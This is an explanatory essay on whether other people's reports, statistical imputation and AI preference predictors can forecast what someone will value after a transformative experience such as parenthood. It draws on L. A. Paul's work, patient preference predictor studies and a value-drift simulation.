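# Predicting what a person will value after a life-changing experience from the reports of people who have had it

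## Choosing an experience that may change what you value

A transformative experience teaches a person something she could learn only by having it, and changes her core preferences, the things she cares about most. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the term this meaning in a 2014 book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* traces earlier versions of the idea to David Lewis and Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Paul's standard example is having a first child, but emigrating, going to war or training for a demanding profession can also qualify. People facing such a choice often ask others who have already made it, and who have learned something that only the experience can teach. It is less clear how well their answers predict what someone else will come to value, or whether she should act on the prediction.

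Ana, a hypothetical 34-year-old nurse, is unsure whether to have a child. She has a willing partner and enough money, so the decision depends on what her life would be like. Her sister has two children and seems sincere when she says she would never go back to life without them. An older colleague decided against children at about Ana's age, and she also seems sincere when she says she has never wished otherwise.

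### What a child would teach Ana, and what it would change

Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, calls an experience epistemically transformative when it is new in kind to the person and she can only learn what it is like by having it. An experience is personally transformative when it changes a core preference or her sense of what kind of person she is. Only an experience that is both is transformative in the strict sense. Tasting durian for the first time is only epistemically transformative, because it teaches her something no description could but doesn't change the rest of her life.

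Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, models the epistemic change on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, knows all the physics of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul argues that a person without children is in Mary's position before she sees red. Ana has held many newborns at work, but on Paul's view that teaches her how to hold a baby and very little about what it is like to carry, bear and raise her own. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman disagrees, arguing that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has at least some evidence of what having a child is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that such a person may already have gone through the change. Having a child could then be transformative for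 Ana but not for someone who has cared for a sibling.

Ana may also come to care about different things. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes people who were fairly indifferent to raising a child and came to value it above almost everything else once the child arrived. Paul lists smaller questions that a prospective parent also cannot answer, such as whether she will care less about her career, love her partner more or less, or still love her cat as much.

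Both changes cause problems for the usual standard of careful choice, which is expected value. For each option, Ana judges how much she would value each possible outcome and how likely it is, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. She then chooses the option with the higher total. Suppose she rates a contented life as a parent at 8 out of 10 and a strained one at 4, and gives them chances of 70 and 30 percent. Having a child is then worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8. If she is sure that a childless life would be a 7, she should stay childless.

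Paul argues that Ana has no sound way to arrive at the 8 and the 4 that the sum requires. She would ordinarily imagine herself in each life and see how it strikes her, but she cannot imagine an experience of a kind she has never had. A cautious rule that doesn't use probabilities, such as "take the option whose worst outcome is least bad", does not help, because she would still need to know how bad the worst outcome is.

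A second difficulty is that becoming a parent would change Ana's preferences. As a parent, she might rate the same two lives at 9 and 6, which would bring the total to 8.1 and reverse the advice. The method does not specify whether she should use her current values or the ones she would acquire. In *Transformative Experience*, Crockett (2026) names the same two obstacles to comparing the options: we do not know what the experience will be like, and it will change how we value things.

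According to Villiger's *Transformative Experience* (2024), some decision theorists see less of a puzzle because they think a rational person acts on her current preferences and a transformative choice is simply a very uncertain one. Ana would still want evidence to reduce that uncertainty, and the obvious place to look is other people's lives.

### Filling in a value that nobody has observed

Statisticians have a notation for Ana's situation. Let Y be how much a person values her life at some later date, say when Ana is 44. Y(1) is the value Y would take if the event happened, in this case if she had a child, and Y(0) is the value it would take otherwise. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the effect of the event on that one person. Nobody ever observes both outcomes, because at 44 Ana will either be a mother or not. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. If W is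 1 for people who had a child and 0 for everyone else, then a survey records

Y = W × Y(1) + (1 − W) × Y(0).

The survey records Y(1) for Ana's sister and Y(0) for the colleague. *Causal Inference* (2017) treats the value not observed for each woman as missing data. For Ana, at 34, both values are missing. Her life so far is only a rough guide to Y(0), because she has not yet experienced being childless at 44 or 64.

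Imputation means filling in a value that nobody has observed for one person from values observed in other people. In the simplest form, a researcher estimates Ana's Y(1) as the average Y of parents who match her on recorded characteristics, such as age, income and health, and her Y(0) as the average Y of childless people who match her. *Estimating Causal Effects Under Interference Using Bayesian Generalized Propensity Scores* (2018) argues that every method of estimating a cause's effect imputes the missing outcomes, explicitly or implicitly. Imputing from matched people depends on unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone had a child is unrelated to how she would value either life. According to *Statistical modeling* (2020), many machine-learning methods also impute missing values from the similarity of people's recorded characteristics.

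Paul and Healy explain in *Transformative Treatments* that scientists who cannot learn the effect on an individual ask instead about the average effect on a group. This average hides differences between people, which Paul sorts into four classes. Lucky Parents are people with children whose outcome with children, Y(1), is higher than their outcome without them, Y(0). Unlucky Parents are people with children for whom Y(1) is lower. The same comparison divides people without children into Lucky and Unlucky Child-frees. If Ana knew how large the four classes were, she could base her choice on the odds. But membership depends on both outcomes and each person experiences only one, so even Ana's sister cannot find out which class she herself is in.

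Paul allows one case in which a report would be enough. If a perfect physical duplicate of Ana had a child and then told her what values to assign, Ana could use those numbers to choose by expected value. Paul dismisses the case as science fiction. Imputation instead uses reports from several thousand strangers, each a little like Ana.

If Ana is asked what she wants now, her answer describes preferences she already has, and so does a prediction of that answer from her past behaviour. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes how Netflix suggests films to a viewer based on her earlier choices, but Ana has no earlier choices as a mother.

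A friend could instead try to work out what Ana would want if she knew more. He might correct her beliefs about fertility, sleep or the cost of childcare, but she would still judge the facts by her current values. People can fail to see why a fact matters until they experience it. Villiger quotes the philosopher David Sobel on revelatory experiences, after which we find an importance in familiar facts to which we "had previously been dead".

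Simulation tries to model Ana's own future. Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, propose AI simulations of how an individual's life might unfold under different conditions, but concede that nobody yet knows whether such models are feasible. Simpler AI-generated future selves already exist, and Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, study their influence on decisions. Science News, in *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, describes a 2026 experiment with almost 200 people who faced a tough decision. Some chatted with one, two or three avatars of themselves, each of which had taken a different path, while a control group only imagined their future selves. The avatars showed only good outcomes. Among people who met three avatars, including one for an option suggested by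 the AI, 20 percent of choices went to that option. That figure measures the avatar's influence on choices, not whether people would go on to feel as content as the avatar. An imputed value is at least based on people who have lived the life in question, and a simulation that learned from such people would also rely on imputation.

### The imputation argument

The reasoning that leads from other people's reports to a reason for Ana has five premises.

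1. Accurate reports: people who have lived the experience report accurately how much they value it.
2. No selection: the people who report are not a biased sample.
3. Likeness: Ana resembles them in what determines the response.
4. Stability: acting on the prediction does not make it false.

So Ana would come to value the experience about as much as they do.

5. Authority: what she would come to value is a reason for her to choose it now.

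So, if they value it highly, Ana has a reason to have a child.

Premises 1 to 4 concern facts, and each can fail. Premise 1 fails if Ana's sister praises motherhood because she would be ashamed not to. Premise 2 requires the average Y(1) among the parents who answer to equal the average Y(1) among everyone with the same recorded characteristics. It fails if mothers who regret having children keep quiet, or if most women who have children always longed for them. Premise 3 requires in addition that Ana's own Y(1) be close to that average. Even a flawless sample would mislead her if women with her recorded characteristics respond to motherhood in very different ways. Premise 4 fails if the forecast changes the outcome, for instance because Ana expects bliss, so she prepares less and mistakes ordinary exhaustion for failure.

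Premise 5 differs in kind because no survey could establish it. Paul objects to the argument partly because she doubts that testimony can supply the value Ana needs. One reason for her doubt is that, in the example from *Becoming a Vampire* (Paul 2014), friends who have turned into vampires now have vampires' preferences. She also objects that following such evidence can alienate a person from who she is now.

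Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, defends a related but more cautious argument. If 95 percent of new parents would prefer to be childless again, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified example, Ana should think there is a 95 percent chance that her future self would have that preference. Pettigrew combines the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight, so the values Ana would come to have only partly determine her decision.

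How Ana's values would change also bears on premise 5. Paul and Healy imagine psychologists who randomly assign students to be bitten by a vampire. All the bitten students come to love being vampires, while the control group's preferences stay the same. The bite may have uncovered a wish the students already had, or it may have replaced their wishes with a vampire's, and the data fit both explanations. Paul and Healy find the same ambiguity in real research on whether economics courses make students more selfish, and they think having a child may raise it too. The difference doesn't affect a prediction of what Ana will say at 44, but it matters to whether she should listen to it at 34, because a wish she already has, even without knowing it, seems to have a stronger claim on her than one the experience would give her.

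The conclusion gives Ana a reason to have a child, but other considerations can outweigh it. Applying the same five premises to childless people's reports may also give her a reason to remain childless, so she needs an estimate of Y(0) as much as one of Y(1).

### What a report may express

Y stands for how much a person values her life, which people describe in several ways. Ana's sister could mean any of four things when she says that motherhood has been good.

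| What she expresses | How she might say it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "My life is a 7 out of 10." | Whether it was a 5 or a 9 before |
| Preference | "I would rather live with children than without." | Whether she is right about the life she did not have |
| Being glad she did it | "I'm glad I had Leo." | Whether she would have been just as glad of another choice |
| Changed priorities | "I stopped caring about promotion." | Whether the change is for the better |

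People can prefer a life that they find less satisfying. The sister may rate her life lower than she did before she had children and still prefer it to the old one. The novelist Zadie Smith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that her child gives her joy but not much pleasure, and describes that joy as a mixture of terror, pain and delight. It is not obvious how to rate that mixture on a scale from 0 to 10.

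Being glad is the easiest of the four to misread. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains that it means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which is different from feeling happy. Harman's example is a fourteen-year-old who considers conceiving a child. She can correctly foresee that she would love the child and be glad of him, yet she should wait. If she waits, she can expect to be glad of that too, so the same reasoning supports both choices. Ana's sister and her colleague can therefore both be telling the truth. Gladness alone is also weak evidence about whether Y(1) is higher than Y(0). The sister is glad to have Leo, whom she already loves, and she could be just as glad while advising Ana against having children.

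Changed priorities affect how to read the other three. Paul notes that a prospective parent might assign life with a child a negative value under her present preferences, but having the child might change those preferences so that the value becomes positive. Y(1) − Y(0) is then a rating by a mother's standards minus a rating by a childless woman's. Paul and Healy conclude that a transformative event spoils the comparison with a control group, even in a randomised experiment. That seems too strong for a measure such as a satisfaction score, where the average difference between the groups still exists and still has a cause. But the difference would not show that anyone became better off by standards she held throughout. Suppose mothers like Ana and childless women like Ana both average 7.4 on life satisfaction, and nine in ten of the mothers say they would choose motherhood again. These findings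 are consistent, but Ana would get different advice depending on which one her adviser used for Y.

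## How AI systems predict a preference they have never observed

No dataset contains Ana's Y(1), the value she would place on her life at 44 if she had a child. A program that advises her has to predict it from other data, and engineers have three main ways of doing this. They can combine her ratings of other things with ratings from people who have children, give a language model a description of her, or train a language model further on her emails and posts. Researchers have tested such predictions most in medicine, where doctors sometimes have to guess what an unconscious patient would choose.

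### Filling one empty cell in a table

Collaborative filtering predicts how someone would rate a thing she has not tried, using the ratings of people who have tried it. Spotify, as de Font-Reaulx notes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), can predict whether a listener will like a band she has never heard from population-level data and the music she already plays. The method works on any table of people and ratings. Suppose Ana and three parents have rated three experiences from 0 to 10:

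| | Living abroad | Minding a relative's baby | Raising a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | ? |
| Bea | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Carl | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Dina | 10 | 5 | 6 |

The simplest guess for the empty cell is the parents' average, 6.7. Collaborative filtering instead splits every rating into four parts:

rating = overall average + person's offset + experience's offset + (person's trait × experience's trait)

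The person's offset captures how generous a rater she is, and the experience's offset captures how much people in general like it. The product at the end measures the match between the two. For Ana and raising a child, the formula gives

6 − 1 + 1 + (1 × 2) = 8.

The program infers the trait from the ratings alone. It begins with arbitrary numbers, predicts the eleven known ratings from them, measures the errors, and adjusts the numbers until the errors stop shrinking. Here it could settle on a trait of 1 for Ana and Bea and −1 for Carl and Dina, with −3 for living abroad, 1 for minding a baby and 2 for raising a child. Someone looking at the table might call the trait fondness for home life. These numbers reproduce all eleven ratings exactly and predict that Ana would give raising a child an 8. A reader can check this by eye, because both of Ana's known ratings are two points below Bea's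 and Bea gives raising a child a 10. Real tables hold thousands of people, need many traits and never fit exactly, so programs also penalise large numbers to avoid fitting noise.

Since the last column contains reports from people who have raised a child, this method can in principle predict how Ana would rate raising a child after doing it. It can even allow for changes that parenthood brings about, provided that it would change Ana as it changed parents who once rated things as she does now. Whether the method finds such parents depends on when they gave their other ratings. If Bea rated living abroad after she became a mother, the program is comparing Ana's tastes at 34 with a mother's tastes, and motherhood may have produced or hidden the resemblance. The formula also treats the gaps in the table as accidental, although people mostly choose whether to have children.

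De Font-Reaulx raises two other limits. Some outcomes, such as a new kind of catastrophe, have no precedent, so there are no ratings to predict from. Many other values depend on a highly personal context, in which precedents predict poorly. Millions of people have become parents, but few had a partner, job and family like Ana's.

### Giving a language model a profile

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. To use one for Ana, an engineer writes a profile with her age, work, family and opinions, adds a question such as how satisfied she would be ten years after having a child, and lets the model continue the text. The engineer doesn't alter the model, so everything specific to Ana is in the profile, and the rest of the answer comes from patterns in what other people, including parents, have written. This is a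 form of imputation, but nobody can list the people whose reports supplied the value.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Park and colleagues, a group from Stanford and Google DeepMind, tested language-model copies of 1,052 real people. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours on subjects ranging from childhood to immigration policy. The copies then answered the General Social Survey, a long American questionnaire on attitudes and behaviour, and the researchers compared their answers with the participants' own. The copies matched the participants' answers about 85 percent as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

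That figure is a ratio. If a participant repeats 80 percent of her answers after two weeks and her copy matches 68 percent of them, the copy scores 68/80, or 85 percent. Earp and colleagues nevertheless compare "85% accuracy" with the record of human surrogates, and Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, writes that the copies inferred preferences correctly 84 percent of the time. Both comparisons overstate how well the copies do, because nobody divides a relative's score by the patient's own consistency.

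A program can also be accurate about a group without being accurate about individuals. Suppose 60 of 100 patients want a treatment. A program that answers yes for 60 patients picked at random gets the group total right, but on average it is right about only 52 individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). A program that answers yes for everybody overestimates the total by 40 but is right about 60 individuals. A health service planning its budget would prefer the random program, but a patient would be slightly better off with the other one, even though neither uses any information about her.

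Studies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, show how easily accuracy about average choices can be mistaken for accuracy about individuals. The studies used discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments that differ in features such as benefit and side effects. The model was given some of the answers and predicted others. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports average accuracies of 70.5 and 69.9 percent in two experiments. In a third, which varied the number of sample questions, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five to 64 percent with ten, then levelled off. The model also did better when the treatments differed more conspicuously, and patients presumably agree most on those questions. A follow-up by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, describes this earlier work as predicting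 average choices from data in which preferences were homogeneous. It treats whether the models can predict individuals who differ from one another as an open question.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether several language models could predict a person's moral choices about which patient should receive a donated kidney. The researchers gave each model 20 decisions by one respondent and asked it to predict that respondent's other decisions. The models showed little or no systematic improvement over their predictions without examples. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions, separately for each respondent, correctly predicted 82.4 percent of the remaining ones, or 76.1 percent in a version that allowed respondents to be undecided. The 20 decisions therefore contained enough information about the individual, but the language models failed to use it. Models have improved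 a great deal since then, and a 2026 model might close the gap. The result still shows why a fluent answer that mentions someone's profile is weak evidence that the profile shaped the prediction.

### Training a model on what a person has written

An engineer can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of texts, in Ana's case her emails, messages, blog posts and perhaps medical records. At each step the program predicts the next fragment of her text, measures its error, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual fragment more likely. Marchegiani describes the result as a model that adopts a person's tone, vocabulary, recurring phrases and common views. The engineer then asks the model the question and treats its answer as an estimate of Ana's.

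The method assumes that a text resembling Ana's writing will also contain Ana's choice, an assumption Marchegiani disputes. Fine-tuning also discards context. Unless the text itself shows it, the model cannot learn that Ana wrote one message as a joke, another after a death in the family, and a third fifteen years ago. It tends to reproduce whichever view she expressed most often. Marchegiani imagines a patient, Alice, who spent most of her life in a church that forbids withdrawing life support and has recently confided her doubts to one friend. Most of her messages reflect the old view, so the model would probably reproduce it.

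### Why learning from the past leaves out future selves

Alice's problem is general. A program that learns Ana's values only from what she has already written or done can at best describe the person she has been. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a simulation study from Google DeepMind, express this in one equation. If V is what a user values and M is her AI assistant's model of those values, the assistant updates M at each step by the rule

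new M = (1 − λ) × old M + λ × V,

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the assistant learns. With λ = 0.1, the user's latest values make up 10 percent of M, the values one step earlier 9 percent, those before that 8.1 percent, and so on into the past. Over a long history these weights add up to 100 percent, so the values she has yet to acquire get a weight of zero. Setting λ to 1 would only make M a copy of her present values. Pettigrew's proposal, in which past, present and future selves all have a say, needs something that no such rule can supply, because the future self's values have to come from a forecast.

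If having a child abruptly changed Ana's values and they then stayed the same, an assistant with λ = 0.1 would need 22 steps to close 90 percent of the gap between its estimate and her new values. It would detect no gap before the birth.

Tomašev and colleagues calculated how much this lag harms users when the assistant also influences them. They simulated 1,000 users, each with an assistant, and represented each user's values as a position in an abstract 60-dimensional space. One position suits current social conditions best, and it drifts as conditions change. At each step, users move a little towards their neighbours' values and, as they learn from experience, a little towards the best position. The assistant also pulls them towards M, which represents what they used to value, with strength α. A user's utility falls as their distance from the best position grows.

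Stronger pulls led to lower utility. For a single user and assistant under steady drift, the researchers derive the distance by which she trails behind the best position:

distance = drift speed × (α + λ) / (λ × w),

where w is how fast she learns from experience. With the simulation's default values (a drift of 0.002 per step, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), a user without an assistant's pull trails by 0.04. At the default pull of α = 0.1 she trails by 0.08, and at α = 0.5 by 0.24. On a scale where a perfect fit scores 1, her own utility would be about 0.997, 0.987 and 0.89 respectively. Slow drift is therefore cheap unless the pull is strong.

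Sudden change does much more harm, and it's closer to Ana's situation. In one run, the researchers moved the best position a long way at step 30. Users with a weak pull recovered quickly, but those with α = 0.5 remained badly adapted. They also kept relying on their assistants, because people in the model use an assistant when it agrees with them, regardless of whether either fits the world. A faster-learning assistant reduced the harm, and recovery took longest when the pull was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

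The simulated users are equations, and the researchers assumed the pull towards the past. The simulation therefore estimates how large the loss would be if assistants did influence people in this way. It also gives every user a best position to move towards, though the researchers make no ethical claim that fitting in with one's society is good. Ana has no such position to aim at, because part of what she is trying to decide is whether the values she would acquire as a mother are better than her present ones.

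De Font-Reaulx offers a partial remedy for the gap in observed behaviour. A program could infer some of a person's values from others, because people value many things as a means to something else. Someone who wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine prevents it will value the vaccine, even if she has never had the chance to choose it. The value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the value it adds by changing the chances of everything else she cares about. This would let a program predict that Ana will value a reliable babysitter, because she already values sleep and her job. But this method holds basic values fixed while working out the rest, and a transformative experience changes basic values.

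### Patient preference predictors

Medicine has the most developed proposals because the need is common and urgent. When a patient cannot decide, doctors usually ask a relative or another surrogate what the patient would have chosen, a standard ethicists call substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found surrogates were wrong in about a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls surrogates no more reliable than chance, but being right two thirds of the time is better than chance if there are only two options.

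In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor (P3). *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes their plan to survey a large population about their age, sex, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and about what treatment they would want in various hypothetical emergencies. A statistical model would then use the answers to estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would most likely choose. According to Earp and colleagues, there is evidence that a P3 using only basic demographic data could match human surrogates. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction from demographic groups would fail to respect the patient's autonomy, because it would not rest on her own reasons.

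In 2024, Earp and several co-authors responded to that objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They proposed the personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a language model fine-tuned on data that the patient had produced or that described her. They had not built a working system, and the proposal drew fifteen published responses in one journal alone. By early 2026 the group was still working on a detailed prototype.

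*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used conventional machine learning to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if her heart and breathing stopped. The data came from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, another on the kind of data found in electronic health records, and a personalised one on richer information about individual preferences. They tested each model on a fifth of the participants after training it on the rest, and rotated the groups so that every participant was used for testing once. The best model was correct 70.6 percent of the time. All three models predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and 70.6 percent is about as good as or better than typical figures for surrogates in earlier studies.

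The comparison with partners is the most informative because the model and the partners predicted the same people's answers to the same question. The model's score of 70.6 percent is harder to interpret by itself. If 65 percent of the participants wanted resuscitation, answering yes for everyone would score 65 percent, and the model would have improved on that by less than six percentage points.

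### The dispute over feasibility and usefulness

Starke and Jox, two of the sceptics whom Earp and colleagues answer in their 2026 reply, went on to help build the Swiss prototype. They had warned that language models give inconsistent answers, react to the framing of a question, and may fall back on the majority view in their general training data even when the patient held the opposite view. Other critics noted that politeness or word choice in a prompt can change the output. Earp and colleagues concede that current models have these weaknesses. They reply that framing also affects human surrogates, and that engineers can control how strongly fine-tuning overrides the original training, for instance by repeating the fine-tuning. Some critics also object that a statistical prediction can never be certain, and Earp and colleagues answer that no surrogate offers certainty either. They conclude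 that only experiments can settle the matter.

That is a fair reply to a claim that the P4 is impossible, and the Swiss result partly supports it. But neither the Swiss team nor Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on anyone's writing, so their results don't show that fine-tuning works. Marchegiani points out that Park's team put each interview transcript in the prompt, and she expects a model that has only been fine-tuned on a person's text to do worse than one with the text in its prompt.

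Marchegiani's main objection is that the P4 is unnecessary when the patient's writing contains evidence that bears on the decision, and unhelpful and misleading when it doesn't. If Alice wrote to a friend last month that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and attached to a machine, her family should read that message, with its date and context. If she wrote nothing relevant, the P4 still produces an answer, but draws it from the population patterns of the original model, and the answer may sound exactly like Alice. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would return the patient's verbatim statements on both sides of the question, with links to their sources. She admits that this exposes more private material and may leave a family undecided.

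A pilot by Basu (2026), *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, supports the worry about misleading output. Basu gave four language models two patient cases, one in oncology and one in cardiology, each with a statement of what the patient cared about, such as quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values in every trial, but their recommendations moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive treatment. In some models, a quarter or more of the shifts did not go in the direction the patient's values implied. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations scored 3.5 on that scale, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.0. Part of what looks like a patient's preference can therefore be the default of the model the hospital uses. The sizes of the shifts are rough because the pilot used only two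 cases and the models scored their own recommendations.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, however, because evidence can help predict an answer without stating it. In the kidney experiment, none of a respondent's 20 earlier decisions showed what he would decide next, but a model fitted to them predicted about four in five of the rest correctly. A relative reading the same 20 decisions would struggle to weigh them as consistently. In such cases the personal data exist, and a model is needed to combine them. The objection is stronger against a fluent fine-tuned model than against predictors in general.

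Ana's question falls on the unhelpful side of the dilemma almost by definition, because her messages cannot contain the values she will have as a mother. A search tool would return only what she thought about children before having any. Marchegiani regards population patterns as a poor substitute for the patient's own words in a surrogate decision. But when the task is to predict what someone will value after a life-changing experience, other people's reports are the main evidence, though it remains an open question whether a prediction drawn from a group is really about Ana.

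Bishop similarly objects to the P4 that a model built on static data cannot account for spiritual insights, existential revelations or the influence of love. Earp and colleagues respond that relatives also rely on old memories. This supports using the P4 in place of relatives, but it doesn't show that the P4 can predict what a person will value after such a change.

### What the predictions were checked against

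Each of these tests needed a correct answer to compare its predictions with:

| Test | Human comparison | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | Participants' partners, who did worse | Present wish about a future cardiac arrest |
| Park and colleagues | The participants themselves two weeks later | Present survey answers |
| Cheng | Surrogates' accuracy in general | Choices between hypothetical treatments |
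| *Who Gets the Kidney?* | None | Choices about hypothetical patients |

None of these tests measured what people value after an experience. Each test compared predictions with what a person said or chose at about that time, and in the treatment and kidney studies the person was only imagining the situation. A participant who says she would refuse resuscitation may be as wrong about what she will later want as a childless person imagining parenthood. If she is wrong, a program that predicts her refusal perfectly will be wrong too.

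For substituted judgment this is partly deliberate, since the aim is to recover what the patient wanted when she was last able to decide. Even there, stated choices are an imperfect measure. Earp and colleagues say that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) should identify the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, which may not be the one she would have picked. On this view, a patient who refused injections only because of a phobia should still get them, but a test that scores predictions against stated choices would count that recommendation as wrong.

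*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* separates a patient's present preferences about a future condition from the preferences of the future person, and cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unexpected ways. If that rate applied to a yes-or-no choice like the Swiss one, and changes of mind were independent of the model's errors, a model that predicts 70.6 percent of present wishes correctly would predict 0.706 × 0.7 + 0.294 × 0.3 = 58 percent of later wishes correctly. A perfect predictor of present wishes would reach only 70 percent.

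The closest thing to the missing test comes from surgery. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) reviews 68 studies that used machine learning to predict how patients would rate their own pain, function, satisfaction or quality of life after a medical event, most often a joint or spine operation. The programs used only information from before those ratings, and the researchers checked the predictions against them. The usual score was the AUROC, the chance that a program ranks a random patient with a good outcome above a random patient with a bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best results reported by the studies had a median of 0.77 and ranged from 0.42 to 0.94. The most useful predictor was how patients had rated themselves beforehand.

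These results are encouraging for the imputation argument because they concern people who have lived through the event. But they are modest, and only one study tested its model on an outside group of patients. A knee replacement also affects a patient's knee pain more than it affects what she cares about. The review's data cannot support its further claim that knowing how a patient would assess her life after an intervention tells us whether she would prefer it. This claim is the authority premise, which needs a separate argument.

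A test for Ana's case would need people who have not yet decided whether to have a child. Researchers could recruit several thousand childless adults, record their life satisfaction, priorities and ratings of other experiences, and collect their writing with permission. Each program would predict two sets of answers for every participant, one for five years after having a child and one for the same date without a child. The researchers would seal the predictions, because participants who saw them might act on them. Five years later, they would ask the participants the same questions and score each program on its predictions for the life each person had led.

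The programs would have to predict better than chance, and they should also be compared with four other methods: assuming that each participant's original answers stay the same, using the average answers of existing parents, asking participants for their own forecasts, and asking a partner or close friend for a forecast. The most informative score would come from participants whose priorities had changed, since assuming no change is wrong for all of them, and a program that has learned only people's past priorities will be wrong too. Even a program that passed would have shown its accuracy about motherhood only for women who went on to have children, and about childless life only for those who did not.

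## Whether other people's testimony can tell you what an experience is worth

Any prediction of what Ana would value as a mother, whether by a friend or a program, depends on what parents have said or written. Paul has doubts about such testimony because Ana wants to know how good her own life would be, whereas people once had children because they needed an heir or more help on the farm. The value of each outcome therefore includes what it would be like for her to live it, and Paul thinks this part could be good or bad enough to outweigh the rest.

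The next premise, which Mary's first sight of red illustrates, is that Ana can learn what motherhood is like only by living it. Paul also borrows David Lewis's example of Vegemite, whose taste no one can learn from lessons, however thorough. Hearing that it resembles Marmite helps only people who have tasted Marmite. So Ana can't work out even a rough value for motherhood. If she guesses 8 and later finds that 8 was right, she was lucky, because she had no good reason to choose that number.

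*Becoming a Vampire* opens with an example in which the testimony is strongly favourable. You have one chance to become a vampire, through a painless bite that will change you permanently. All your friends, whose interests and lives were like yours, have already accepted. They say that life now has a purpose it lacked, that they would never go back, and that modern vampires drink only the blood of cows and chickens. When you ask what it is like, they answer that a human couldn't understand. Paul says that what they can tell you is incomplete and that you have to weigh it by your own preferences.

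### Judging the value without knowing the feeling

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) argues that people can estimate the value of a new kind of experience even though nobody can fully know in advance what it is like. Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, may value the taste of sugar more than her guard does, even if it tastes the same to both of them. How an experience feels and how much someone values it are therefore separate facts, and a person can have evidence about its value without knowing how it feels. People who have never been tortured know they would hate it, partly because victims have said so.

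In one example, Mary reads about a fairground closet that gives visitors an experience new to almost all of them. Entry is free, and all of its several thousand visitors have greatly valued the experience. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too, so it would be rational for her to go in. She can also use mixed reports. If half the people who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, she can give each outcome a probability of 0.5 and decide according to her attitude to risk.

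Dougherty and colleagues also think that Paul's argument would make it impossible to decide almost anything rationally. A first date, for example, might eventually lead to a child, so if Mary could put no value on having a child, she couldn't rationally decide whether to accept the date.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, makes the same point with a mysterious box, and adds that the people who opened it visibly lead more fulfilling lives. She then considers Cecile, who can't imagine the devotion or the exhaustion that parents describe. Cecile can ask parents what they have gained and lost, and ask people who grew old without children the same question. She can also consult an adviser who knows how parenthood has turned out for people of her personality type. Some of these people may mislead her, for instance by not mentioning how hard breast-feeding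 can be. Harman replies that poor information makes Cecile's decision worse but not irrational, because a decision is rational if it makes sense given the person's evidence.

Parents may also unintentionally mislead Cecile if they take being glad that their children exist as evidence that their lives are better. Harman proposes asking them for reasons. If Ana's sister says only that she couldn't bear to lose Leo, she has described her attachment to him. Her judgement deserves more weight if she lists what Leo has added to her life and what she has given up for him, and compares that with the life she would otherwise have had. Asking for reasons can expose a confused comparison, but the sister still has to imagine a childless life.

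Ana can also draw on her own past. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations about parenthood are enough for a rational choice. A nurse who works nights already knows what it is like to go without sleep, which is one of the more predictable parts of having a baby.

According to Dougherty and colleagues, Paul concedes that Mary can rationally rely on testimony about the closet and in the simple durian case, but maintains that many transformative experiences are harder because people vary widely in how much they value them. Dougherty and colleagues accept the difficulty but deny that it comes from the novelty of the experience. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, even though toothpaste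 is familiar.

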